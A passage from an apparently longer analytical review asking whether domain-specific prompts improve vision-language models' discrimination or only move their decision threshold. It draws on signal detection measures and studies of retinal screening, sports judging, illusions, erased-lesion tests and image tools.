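Some prompts warn about unusual cases instead. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on medical images of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers or fused kidneys, and on matching images of typical anatomy. Average accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones, largely because the models gave the answer that fits an ordinary body. Mentioning rare variants in the prompt raised accuracy on the rare images by 4 to 14 points in all but one of the models compared, and lowered it by 6 points in that one. When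 the researchers reversed the expectation set by the wording, the gap between typical and rare images reversed too. Many of the questions require a count or a side, so d' and c do not apply directly, but the wording clearly changed the models' default answers.

A list of defects can raise both recall and false alarms. Suppose a model rejects a weld if it matches any of ten listed defects, and each item alone causes a false alarm on 3% of good welds. If these errors are independent, the full list causes false alarms on 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, of good welds. The list also contains criteria, so it may change how the model ranks the welds. The prompt alone is not enough to tell which effect will be larger.

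The mix of labels among worked examples can act like a stated base rate. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether skin lesions were malignant. It also asked GPT-4o and Gemini whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The study kept the number of examples constant and varied the share labeled positive. As that share rose, the models gave more positive answers to the same test images, and the increase was mostly near-linear. The study scored written answers without probabilities, so it could not check whether the models' ranking of the images changed too.

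The same study complicates the formal account. Xu and colleagues used prompts in which the share of malignant examples differed between patients with light and dark skin, and the models' average predictions for the two groups moved apart by up to 30 percentage points. If a prompt adds a different constant to each group's predictions, the ranking within each group stays the same, but the ranking between patients from different groups can change. The overall AUC may then change even though the prompt has taught the model nothing about lesions.

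Finally, many models lean towards one answer before the user adds any domain content. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) mainly studied LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. On three sets of paired questions, it said yes more than 90% of the time, though yes was right for only about half. The researchers reduced this bias by shifting attention in the last eight of the model's 32 layers from the text before the image to the image and the question. On one set, the share of pairs with both answers right more than doubled. A threshold shift alone could produce that gain, because a model that says yes to both questions in a pair gets the pair wrong even if it ranks the two questions correctly.

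Newer models differ in which answer they favor. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 19 models the same 198 portraits with the same instructions. With "AI-generated" as the positive answer, c ranged from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which called 87% of the portraits AI-generated, to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick, which called nearly all of them real. For every human age group, c was close to 0.

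Claude Fable 5, which the researchers tested in July 2026, had the highest d', 3.41. It caught every generated portrait but also flagged 23% of the real photographs, so its balanced accuracy was only 88.6%. With the same d' and a neutral threshold, the equal-width formula gives about 96%. A prompt that only moved the threshold could therefore raise this model's balanced accuracy by about seven points without improving its discrimination.

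### Diabetic eye disease with three prompts

The most direct evidence on images comes from *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025), which used photographs of both eyes from 874 patients with diabetes. By majority vote, three retina specialists had found more than mild diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels) in 190 of the patients. A patient counted as positive if either eye was positive. The study tested the models, all from 2024, in February 2025.

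The minimal prompt asked for a true-or-false grade. The background prompt added definitions from a standard scale for the severity of retinopathy. The few-shot prompt instead placed five photographs with their correct answers before the one to grade. For three of the models, Hunt and colleagues also computed an AUC from the probability each model assigned to "true". The table gives recall, specificity and, where available, AUC.

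| | Minimal | Background | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 / 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.57 / 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.75 / 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 / 0.99 / 0.66 | 0.09 / 0.99 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.91 / 0.63 |
| Grok-2 Vision | 0.24 / 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.22 / 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.94 / 0.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.45 / 0.84 / – | 0.62 / 0.70 / – | 0.56 / 0.74 / – |

Judged by recall alone, GPT-4o improved with each richer prompt. From the minimal to the few-shot prompt, it found about 17 more of the 190 patients with disease. But it also raised about 109 more false alarms, and its AUC did not improve. Hunt and colleagues do not report precision, d' or c for these answers, but all three follow from the published rates and the numbers of patients:

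| | Precision (calculated) | d' (calculated) | c (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, minimal | 0.63 | 1.44 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, background | 0.55 | 1.30 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, minimal | – | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, background | – | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, few-shot | – | 0.79 | 0.25 |

GPT-4o's threshold fell with each prompt, and its precision fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The definitions left its AUC at 0.83, which is consistent with a threshold shift. They barely changed the two weaker models' thresholds, and those models' AUCs stayed within 0.01 of their starting values.

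With the background prompt, Gemini's recall rose from 0.45 to 0.62 while d' barely changed, which looks like a threshold shift. However, the researchers scored each prompt on a somewhat different group of patients because they excluded anyone without a usable answer for both eyes. Gemini returned usable output in 85% of cases with the minimal prompt, 89% with the background prompt and 100% with the few-shot prompt. If the excluded patients were unusually easy or hard to classify, part of the change comes from excluding them. The table has no precision for Gemini because the prevalence within each group is unknown.

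Defenders of written criteria can reasonably reply to the background result that the prompt may not have added any new information, because the severity scale is standard medical knowledge and was probably in the models' training data. A clinic's unpublished referral rule would be a fairer test of their view.

The labels on the five examples may have lowered GPT-4o's threshold. One diseased patient in five would be close to the true rate of 21.7%, but two would suggest a rate of 40%, and an observer who believed that would add about 0.9 to every patient's log-odds of disease.

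### Telling the model that it is an expert

An expert role gives the model no criterion for classifying, so a change in discrimination would be surprising on either view. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an expert role on retinal photographs from ten public collections. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma damage to the optic nerve. The researchers compared their normal prompt with one that added "You are an expert ophthalmologist" and one that only moved the yes-or-no instruction before the question. Each score comes from the probability of yes. The table also gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between that probability and the actual share of positive cases.

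| | AUC: normal | AUC: expert role | AUC: instruction first | Calibration error: normal | Calibration error: expert role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.638 | 0.556 | 0.545 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.806 | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.205 | 0.191 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.806 | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.192 | 0.197 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.593 | 0.573 | 0.609 | 0.672 | 0.676 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.373 | 0.318 |
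| MedGemma 27B | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.767 | 0.180 | 0.177 |

The role did not raise the AUC of any model. It changed the AUC by 0.002 or less in four of the six, and the largest change was a fall of 0.020, no bigger than the effect of moving the answer instruction. Qwen3-VL is the clearest example of probabilities changing without better ranking. Its calibration error fell by 0.055, but its AUC stayed at 0.722. These are averages over many tasks and collections, so opposite changes on individual ones could cancel out.

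Other role prompts have also done little. Mayer and colleagues found no improvement on typical or rare anatomy when they asked models to act as a medical expert. In a small test on the portraits, Kim and colleagues asked four models to answer like a typical person in their twenties or sixties. The share of "AI" answers moved by at most 3.3 points and balanced accuracy by at most 3.8. A role alone therefore seems to have little effect even on the threshold.

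### What experiments on text add

Two studies of text models measured the threshold and discrimination separately, with more control than any of the image studies.

In *Represented but misread*, six pairs of language models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Each pair was a base model, trained only to continue text, and the version its developers had then trained to act as an assistant. One sentence in the prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-generated. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% moved c towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave almost every text the same answer at either figure, so c could not move. On average over all 72 comparisons, c changed by 1.19, and d' changed by 0.14 in no consistent direction. Swapping the order in which the prompt named the two answers moved c by 0.78 and d' by 0.16.

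The threshold view predicts this for a prompt that conveys only a base rate, but the test is fairly easy because many of the models had a d' near or below zero on this task and so had little discrimination to lose. Fourteen comparisons are more informative because the answers in them were never nearly all the same. In these, c changed reliably every time, and d' changed reliably in three.

Most of the models shifted their log-odds by the wrong amount. By the calculation above, an ideal observer would add 2.77 for every text. The base models added only 0.18 to 1.40, and each added nearly the same amount for every text. Five of the six assistant models added between 3.67 and 10.93, and the amount varied considerably between texts. In one model, naming the share of human texts first roughly halved the shift. So a user who mentions that defects are common may get a far larger and less consistent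 change than that information justifies.

Dong and colleagues moved the threshold by steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it answers. They tested text models on whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Steering made all five models they selected more likely to use the tool. In Mistral-Small-24B, for example, the share of tool calls rose from 37% to 55% and the threshold, c, fell from 0.39 to −0.13. But they had chosen the strength of the steering partly to keep d' within 25% of its original value, so the stability of d' is weaker evidence that steering moves only the threshold.

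Their second method gives better evidence. They trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, then tested them on questions not used in training. The threshold moved towards acting in all four, and discrimination did not change significantly in any. On up to five outside benchmarks per model, the AUC changed by at most 0.02. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had acted too rarely, but mostly fell where it had acted too often.

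Dong and colleagues also tried adding a constant, the k of the formula above, to the score of one answer word. When they chose the constant using fifty labelled examples, this worked about as well as steering. Training on correct labels, by contrast, improved discrimination in all four models and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points on new questions of the same kind. It also brought the threshold close to neutral.

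These results carry over to images only in part. A multimodal model also produces its answer by comparing the probabilities of words, so a preference for "yes" or an assumption about base rates can affect the answer in the same way. Xu and colleagues' label-mix result suggests that this happens. But a text model receives every letter of its input, whereas a multimodal model may lose information about a small lesion before the language part of the network can use it. Dong and colleagues showed that the threshold can move on its own, but they did so by changing activations and weights, which does not establish that a prompt full of domain knowledge moves only the threshold. The sizes of the effects on text also don't predict the sizes of the effects on images of welds or retinas.

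### When the threshold does not follow the prompt

*Criterion-Conditional In-Context Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts are often not good at moving the threshold on request, though they should be if moving it is mainly what they do. The tasks were industrial inspection, medical scans and surveillance video. Each prompt contained three labelled examples, one clearly normal, one clearly abnormal and one borderline, such as a nut with a small scratch. The strict and lenient versions differed only in the label on the borderline example, which was "abnormal" in the strict version and "normal" in the lenient one.

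For a new borderline case, the correct answer was "abnormal" after the strict examples and "normal" after the lenient ones. The table shows how often models were right under both standards on borderline cases and on clear cases, where the answer should not change.

| | Inspection: borderline / clear | Medical: borderline / clear | Video: borderline / clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% / 82% | 10% / 34% | 9% / 71% |
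| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% / 89% | 3% / 61% | 8% / 87% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 11% / 83% | 13% / 53% | 4% / 91% |

Independent coin flips would get both borderline answers right 25% of the time. Most of these scores are far lower because the models tended to give the same answer under both standards. The example labels should have helped them, since two of the three examples were abnormal in the strict version and only one in the lenient version. On the medical scans, the low scores for clear cases suggest that GPT-4o also had trouble recognising the conditions.

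Describing the standard in text instead of showing examples made models more consistent on clear cases but no better on borderline ones. More examples helped GPT-4o, whose borderline score on inspection rose from 30% with three examples to 59% with nine, but made little difference to the open models. Training on pairs of strict and lenient prompts worked much better, raising a small Qwen2.5-VL model from 14% to 68% on inspection.

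A prompt may therefore shift the threshold unintentionally, as the five retinal examples apparently did, yet fail to shift it when the user asks for a stricter or more lenient standard. So a change in the number of yes answers is weak evidence that the model is applying the standard in the prompt. In the classroom study by Goyal and colleagues, for instance, nearly all of one model's answers moved to a single level.

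### Changes in ranking that a threshold cannot explain

The eye study also provides the best argument that the prompt did more than move the threshold. With the few-shot prompt, GPT-4o's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.80, which cannot happen if the ranking of cases stays the same. The calculated d' fell further, from 1.44 to 1.01, but that figure assumes the two bell curves have equal widths. The AUC suggests a smaller loss, as does a comparison at a retuned threshold, where both prompts had a recall of 0.86 and specificity was 0.59 with the minimal prompt and 0.56 with the few-shot prompt. With 190 diseased patients, a difference of this size could be partly chance.

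The overlap in missed patients is stronger evidence of re-ranking. Under a pure threshold shift, every patient the model misses with the more lenient prompt would also be missed with the stricter one. GPT-4o missed about 87 diseased patients with the minimal prompt and 70 with the few-shot prompt, so a pure shift should give an overlap (patients missed under every prompt divided by patients missed under any) of about 0.80. The overlap should be at least as high at the retuned thresholds, where recall was nearly equal. Hunt and colleagues report an overlap of 0.35 for GPT-4o, 0.24 for Grok-2 Vision and 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini. The prompts evidently changed which patients received low scores, even where the AUC stayed the same. Random variation between runs may explain some of this, but the prompts seem to have reordered the patients without ranking them any better.

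The choice of example images can matter even when the label mix stays fixed. Kim and colleagues always used two real and two generated portraits as examples. Changing which portraits they used altered 6.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, while repeating the same prompt altered 1.5%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 11.4% and 9.1%, so most of its changes were run-to-run noise.

Examples can also improve a ranking. In *Represented but misread*, showing models sixteen correctly labelled texts, half human and half AI-generated, reliably raised d' in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped. A threshold shift cannot explain the gain, because the labels were balanced and d' was calculated from the AUC. The examples apparently corrected which features the models treated as signs of AI writing, though some models still ranked the chat messages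 worse than chance.

CLIP-type models score each image directly against the text, so changing only the wording can greatly change how they rank images. In Restrepo and colleagues' retinal tests, phrasing the classes as findings raised the AUC of FLAIR, a model trained on eye images, from 0.720 to 0.822. A "with or without disease" phrasing lowered the AUC of MedSigLIP, a general medical model, from 0.582 to 0.373, meaning it ranked healthy eyes above diseased ones more often than not.

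## The case that the limit is what the model sees

A prompt can change how a model ranks two images only if the model represents them differently. Suppose one photograph shows a sound weld and another shows the same weld with a hairline crack too fine to change the model's internal states. An instruction to reject cracked welds then changes both answers or neither. On the perceptual view, many expert judgements depend on details that are missing from the model's internal states, or are present but don't affect its answer, so describing the criteria better does not help.

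### From the image to the answer

Most multimodal models have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a list of numbers. A much smaller network, the projection, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words, often merging neighbouring patches. The language model then processes the converted patches and the prompt, and writes the answer.

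In this standard design, the encoder and the projection receive only the image, so their output is the same whether the prompt is one line or ten pages of welding standards. Some detail may be lost even earlier, when software shrinks a large image or drops frames from a video. For example, in *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026) had to halve the resolution of their longer videos for one model and keep at most 120 frames of each.

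The prompt acts inside the language model, where it affects which image patches contribute to the answer and how the model combines them. Text placed before the image can also change how the language model processes each patch, but text placed after it usually cannot, because each position in the sequence takes in only earlier positions. The images in worked examples also go through the encoder, but they do not change its output for the image being classified. A few designs do feed the question into the visual part of the model.

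In the standard design, this sets a limit on every prompt. Let z be what the language model receives about an image. Let D be the largest difference, over all possible sets of values of z, between the share of expert-positive images and the share of expert-negative images that fall in the set. (Statisticians call D the total variation distance.) For a fixed prompt, the answer depends on the image only through z, so recall H and false-alarm rate F must satisfy

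H − F ≤ D.

Balanced accuracy is therefore at most (1 + D) / 2. If D is 0.4, no wording can raise it above 0.70. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to show that no rule for recombining a model's outputs can add evidence the outputs lack.

D is hard to measure in practice, and a high D does not mean the language model can easily use the information. For example, a crack may change z in a way that the model never learned to connect with the word "crack".

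### Encoding and readout

Encoding is what the model's internal states hold about the image, and readout is how much of that reaches the answer. A d' calculated from answers depends on both. Suppose the encoder's output separates good welds from bad ones with a d' of 2, but the language model adds random error while turning that evidence into an answer. If the error has k times the variance of the original evidence, then

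d' of the answers = 2 / √(1 + k).

With k = 3, the answers have a d' of 1.0 and an AUC of 0.76. If a clearer prompt reduces k to 1, d' rises to 1.41 and the AUC to 0.84, although the encoder's output is unchanged. A higher d' therefore shows that the answers use more of the relevant evidence, but not that the model sees better.

To study encoding separately, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's internal states. If the probe succeeds where the model's answer fails, the problem is readout. But *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that weak results from probes on averaged features do not necessarily mean that the information is absent. Even when a probe succeeds, a prompt may not be able to extract the same information, because the probe has learned from labelled examples.

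### Judging exercise, skating and diving

Sports judging is a good test of the perceptual view because the criteria are easy to write down and the deciding details are small. In April 2026, Monte e Freitas and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and the largest Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models on five tasks:

- Multiple-choice questions about body position in still images of exercises.
- Whether a person in a fitness video follows one instruction, such as keeping the back straight.
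- Whether a video of a squat or an overhead press shows particular errors.
- The judges' score for the execution of a jump, spin or step sequence in figure skating.
- The judges' average execution score for a dive.

One version of the prompt added guidelines that describe correct form, and another described the same points as errors. A third gave one worked example for each possible answer or, for skating and diving, one high-scoring and one low-scoring performance. The table reports balanced accuracy for the first three tasks and rank correlation with the judges' scores for the last two. Rank correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for the same order as the judges' scores. The Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 results are for the versions without extended reasoning.

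| | Chance | Minimal prompt | Correct form described | Errors described | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stills: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Stills: Qwen3-VL | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Stills: InternVL3.5 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Fitness: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Fitness: Qwen3-VL | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
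| Gym errors: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gym errors: Qwen3-VL | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Skating: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0.27 or 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Skating: Qwen3-VL | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Skating: InternVL3.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.21 | – |
| Diving: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.21 |
| Diving: Qwen3-VL | 0 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
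| Diving: InternVL3.5 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The paper gives two different baselines for Gemini on skating, so it is unclear whether guidelines or examples helped there. The skating examples did not fit into InternVL3.5's input.

On the first three tasks, guidelines raised or lowered balanced accuracy by at most about 0.03. But for the fitness and gym videos, the minimal prompt already stated the instruction or described the error, so the guidelines had little to add. The low baselines are better evidence for the perceptual view than the small changes are, because the models had the criterion and still scored close to chance.

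The diving scores are the best result for written criteria. Qwen3-VL's rank correlation with the judges rose from 0.23 to 0.32 with one set of guidelines and 0.35 with the other, which a threshold shift could not cause. However, the reasoning version's correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.09 and 0.10. With 353 dives, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance could explain part of both changes.

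The models also tended to call the form correct. On the stills and the gym videos, they did so much more often than it was labelled correct. On the stills and the fitness videos, descriptions of correct form strengthened this tendency and descriptions of errors weakened it, although both conveyed the same criteria. On the gym videos, the effect was reversed. We would expect shifts like these if prompts only move the threshold.

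To remove the lean, Monte e Freitas and colleagues showed the models two performances and asked which was better. If a model has no preference for the first or second, its accuracy on these pairs estimates the AUC. Gemini was right on 80% of the still pairs, but only 51% of the fitness pairs, 52% of the gym pairs, 59% of the skating pairs and 62% of the dives. Qwen3-VL was right on 69%, 55%, 51%, 56% and 60%, in the same order. The still pairs were easier than the original questions because the researchers had left out borderline positions. For skating and diving, accuracy rose with the gap between the judges' scores, so the models could tell a poor performance from an excellent one but couldn't separate two similar ones.

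The study did not probe the models' internal states, so it cannot establish whether the details were never encoded or were encoded but not used. One result suggests they were not encoded. When the researchers cropped the fitness videos to the athlete, Gemini's balanced accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.60, a larger gain than from any of their prompts. InternVL3.5 improved from 0.54 to 0.57, while Qwen3-VL did not change. The reasoning text from Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 suggests instead that the details were not used, since it often relied on what usually happens, as in "The person is in a squat, so the trunk is likely parallel."

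Models also miss fine differences in animal photographs. Rayeed and colleagues asked 18 open-weight models whether two photographs showed the same individual. The hardest pairs showed either different animals that looked alike or the same animal looking different. On these pairs, 17 of the models had a negative d', between −0.93 and −0.09, because they judged by pose, lighting and background rather than by stripes or spots. A specialist program for recognising individual animals, tested on zebras, did no better on such pairs, with a d' of −0.97. It receives no prompt, so unclear instructions cannot explain its failure. The study did not test whether telling the 18 models to compare only the markings would help.

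### A correct answer lost inside the model

Some perceptual errors occur even though the encoder has registered the detail accurately. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) uses a drawing of a short sloping line inside a circle, with a column of 11 dots at the far right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot, but only six of 131 people chose that dot, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth.

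Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made the same kind of error. Only two of their 299 answers named the top dot. None of the models the researchers asked could name the illusion, so the answers probably did not come from memorized descriptions of it.

The researchers then examined Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose internal states can be inspected. A linear probe recovered the line's angle with an average error of 2.2 degrees from the encoder's output and 2.4 degrees after the projection. Probes also identified the correct dot with an average error of less than one dot. The model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots when counting from the top and 5.6 from the bottom, so the language model did not use the accurate information it had received.

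The team also estimated which digit the model would have written at each of the language model's 64 layers. The correct "1" led between roughly layers 35 and 45, then lost to answers around "5". This evidence is less secure because it comes from one drawing, whose correct answer was always 1. A general preference for "1" in the middle layers would produce the same pattern. Testing drawings with the correct dot elsewhere in the column could rule this out.

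Prompts did little to correct the error. The average answer started at 5.45 and stayed within the normal spread of answers when the prompt named the illusion, told the model to ignore prior knowledge and use only the geometry, or required step-by-step visual reasoning. A hint against the usual answer moved the average by 1.25 dots. The average came close to the top dot, at 1.35, only when the prompt revealed the answer. The researchers also tried 390 introductions, many of which gave the observer an identity, such as a sniper or a poet. None moved the average towards the right answer, which is consistent with the weak effect of expert roles on retinal photographs.

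*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar loss with pictures altered to show an unusual number of something. When two Qwen models gave the familiar number instead of the true one, a probe could read the true number partway through the language model in 49.8% of errors for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The probes showed the true number less clearly in the remaining cases, so some of those errors may come from poor encoding. *Represented but misread* found that information can go unused in text models too.

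An answer that no warning changes may be as useless to a user as one given without a necessary detail. But recovering lost detail requires a sharper image or a better encoder, while training or a different kind of prompt might fix a readout failure, in which the model encodes the detail but doesn't use it.

### Lesions that models report after their removal

In medicine, a model can give the right answer without relying on the visible disease. Gurram and colleagues tested this in October and November 2026 with scans, ultrasound images, X-rays and colonoscopy frames. In 219 images, they used software to replace the lesion with plausible surrounding tissue. As a control, they replaced an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. They asked the same question about every version, such as whether the image showed a polyp.

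Nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images with an intact lesion. They also reported a finding on 41% to 62% of the images with the lesion erased, on 9% to 31% of 288 untouched images without a lesion, and on none of the blank grey images. Since the question alone did not produce the false reports, something in the rest of the image must have contributed.

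Two specialists checked 36 of the erased images and still saw the finding in 16, so some of the models' reports may have been correct. On the 20 images that the specialists accepted as free of the finding, the models still reported it 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%). The sample is small and only one specialist checked each type of image, but it is hard to attribute the whole effect to leftover disease.

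The researchers also tested three models with four prompts on 150 cases. The default prompt already told the model to report only what it could see, and it offered tools for enlarging a region and adjusting contrast. A second version warned more strongly that the question might name something absent and that a false report was a serious error. A third added four solved cases from other patients, including one lesion image before and after erasure. The fourth was a short, plain prompt that offered no tools. The table gives the share of erased lesions that the model still reported, followed by the evidence gap, which is the share of erased images on which the model denied the finding or declined to decide, minus the same share for the control edits. The gap is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect model.

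| | Default | Stronger warning | Warning and solved cases | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41% / 0.44 | 43% / 0.41 | 37% / 0.46 | 53% / 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% / 0.34 | 44% / 0.38 | 53% / 0.31 | 38% / 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% / 0.34 | 47% / 0.40 | 38% / 0.50 | 66% / 0.25 |

The warning helped Claude less than the drop in false reports suggests. Claude reported erased lesions ten points less often, but the evidence gap grew by only four points. This implies that it also reported lesions that were still there about six points less often, so over half of the apparent gain came from a stricter threshold.

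In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced the whole image with another patient's X-ray that had either the same or the opposite label. Two of the systems were text models that never received an image, and one was a simple classifier trained on the output of a specialised X-ray encoder.

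LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, gave only yes answers. Three other multimodal models used the image. They changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label, and 22% to 26% when it was swapped for one with the same label. A model that followed the evidence perfectly would have changed 100% for opposite labels and 0% for matching ones. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15% and 14%, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the disease.

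Ordinary accuracy hid much of this. A text-only model scored 55.3% on all the questions, higher than two of the multimodal models. On the 452 questions whose right answer was always yes, it scored 91.8% and beat every multimodal model that used the image. But on questions that required the X-ray, the best multimodal model had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%, compared with 53.0% for the text-only model.

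Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The X-rays therefore contained evidence that the systems missed or did not use. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 68.5% on questions about whether a finding was present, slightly above the best multimodal model. Because it used a different encoder and was trained on labelled X-rays, its score does not show how much information the multimodal models' own encoders captured.

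### Improving the readout

Defenders of domain prompts can reply that much of this evidence concerns readout, which instructions and examples can improve. In the lesion study, adding the four solved cases raised GPT-6 Astra's evidence gap from 0.34 to 0.50. Nearly all of the gain came from the model more often denying that a lesion was present when it had been erased. The model did not deny intact lesions more often, so a stricter threshold does not explain the gain. The same cases hardly helped Gemini and slightly lowered Claude's gap. The percentages imply only 68 erased images, and the study gives no uncertainty intervals for these comparisons.

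Listing the possible answers in a prompt can also bring out information that an open question does not. When Rayeed and colleagues asked for the common name of an animal or plant, the models were right on average 3.9% of the time. Given four possible names for the same images, they were right 64.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The three wrong names came from the same biological class as the right one, so recognising that an image showed a bird was not enough to choose among four birds. A user with a fixed set of defect names may get the same kind of help by listing them in the prompt.

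Training provides the clearest evidence that readout can improve. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on images with erased lesions, control edits and no lesions. The model's evidence gap rose from 0.34 to 0.76. Its vision encoder was frozen, so the encoder's output for each image did not change and must already have contained the information behind the gain. The control edits make it unlikely that the model had mainly learned to spot altered images, though edits made with unfamiliar tools affected its answers somewhat.

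The gain did not carry over to real pairs of colonoscopy frames with and without a polyp, where the corresponding gap stayed at 0.24 after training. A later version, also trained on unedited images, reached 0.61 at a hospital that had supplied no training images, compared with 0.36 for the original model. So the ordinary frames also contained evidence that the original model had not used.

Some of the remaining errors seem more likely to come from how the images are encoded. In the first trained model, the gap was 0.55 for the smallest quarter of lesions and 0.91 for the largest. The researchers had shrunk every image to at most 768 pixels on its longer side, which removes detail that neither training the language model nor changing the prompt can restore.

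### Prompts that direct image tools

The limit on what a prompt can do applies only if the image enters the model once. A model that can crop or enlarge the image runs the new version through the encoder, which may pick up details it missed the first time. A domain prompt can then affect what the model sees, for instance by telling it to enlarge the edge of the weld before answering.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave instructions of this kind to Gemini Flash models for questions about optical illusions. Some images were altered so that the usual answer to the illusion was wrong. Without tools, the models were nearly perfect on genuine illusions and well below chance on altered ones. Wang and Wang prompted the models to identify the type of question and then follow a procedure for that type. To check whether a line was straight, for example, the model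 had to draw a straight reference line beside it and enlarge the area containing both.

The model usually put the reference line in the right place. But it often gave the expected answer, that the original line was straight, even when the enlarged picture clearly showed it curving away. Wang and Wang do not report accuracy with and without the tools, so their study does not show how often the procedure helped.

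*GAZE* (Alim, Alim and Chalcroft, 2026) measured how tools affected models' performance on 906 brain scans covering 281 rare conditions. Models could enlarge a region, adjust contrast, compare the two halves of the brain, and search medical papers and published images. The table gives a score out of 100 for locating the lesion, then the percentage of correct diagnoses. In every row, the model could work over several turns.

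| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 29.5 / 33.0% | 38.5 / 17.9% |
| Search only | 26.6 / 32.3% | 20.9 / 23.3% |
| Image tools only | 46.8 / 31.9% | 42.1 / 19.3% |
| Image tools and search | 58.2 / 34.9% | 43.2 / 19.8% |

With both kinds of tools, Gemini's location score nearly doubled but its diagnoses barely improved, so finding a lesion is evidently not enough to name a rare disease. The prompt template also included the patient's clinical history, so the model could base a diagnosis partly on text. An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, used tools in only 8% of cases and did not locate lesions significantly better with them, which suggests that merely offering tools is not enough.

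The search results are the closest part of the experiment to a domain prompt, since they add medical knowledge to the model's input. For Qwen3.5, search alone raised correct diagnoses from 17.9% to 23.3% but almost halved the score for locating the lesion. Alim and colleagues suggest that weaker models move their bounding boxes towards the places the retrieved papers emphasise. Domain knowledge can therefore improve a model's diagnosis while making it worse at finding the lesion.

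## Whether gains carry over between settings and datasets

Users usually test a prompt on a few photographs before applying it to many more, often from another factory, hospital or camera. If the prompt supplies a criterion the model lacked, it should also help with other images that experts judge by that criterion. If it only moves the threshold, its benefit should depend on how common positives are and whether the model was already too strict or too lenient. The welding study is a useful test because it applied one method to two sets of photographs and three standards.

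### Two sets of welds and one expert

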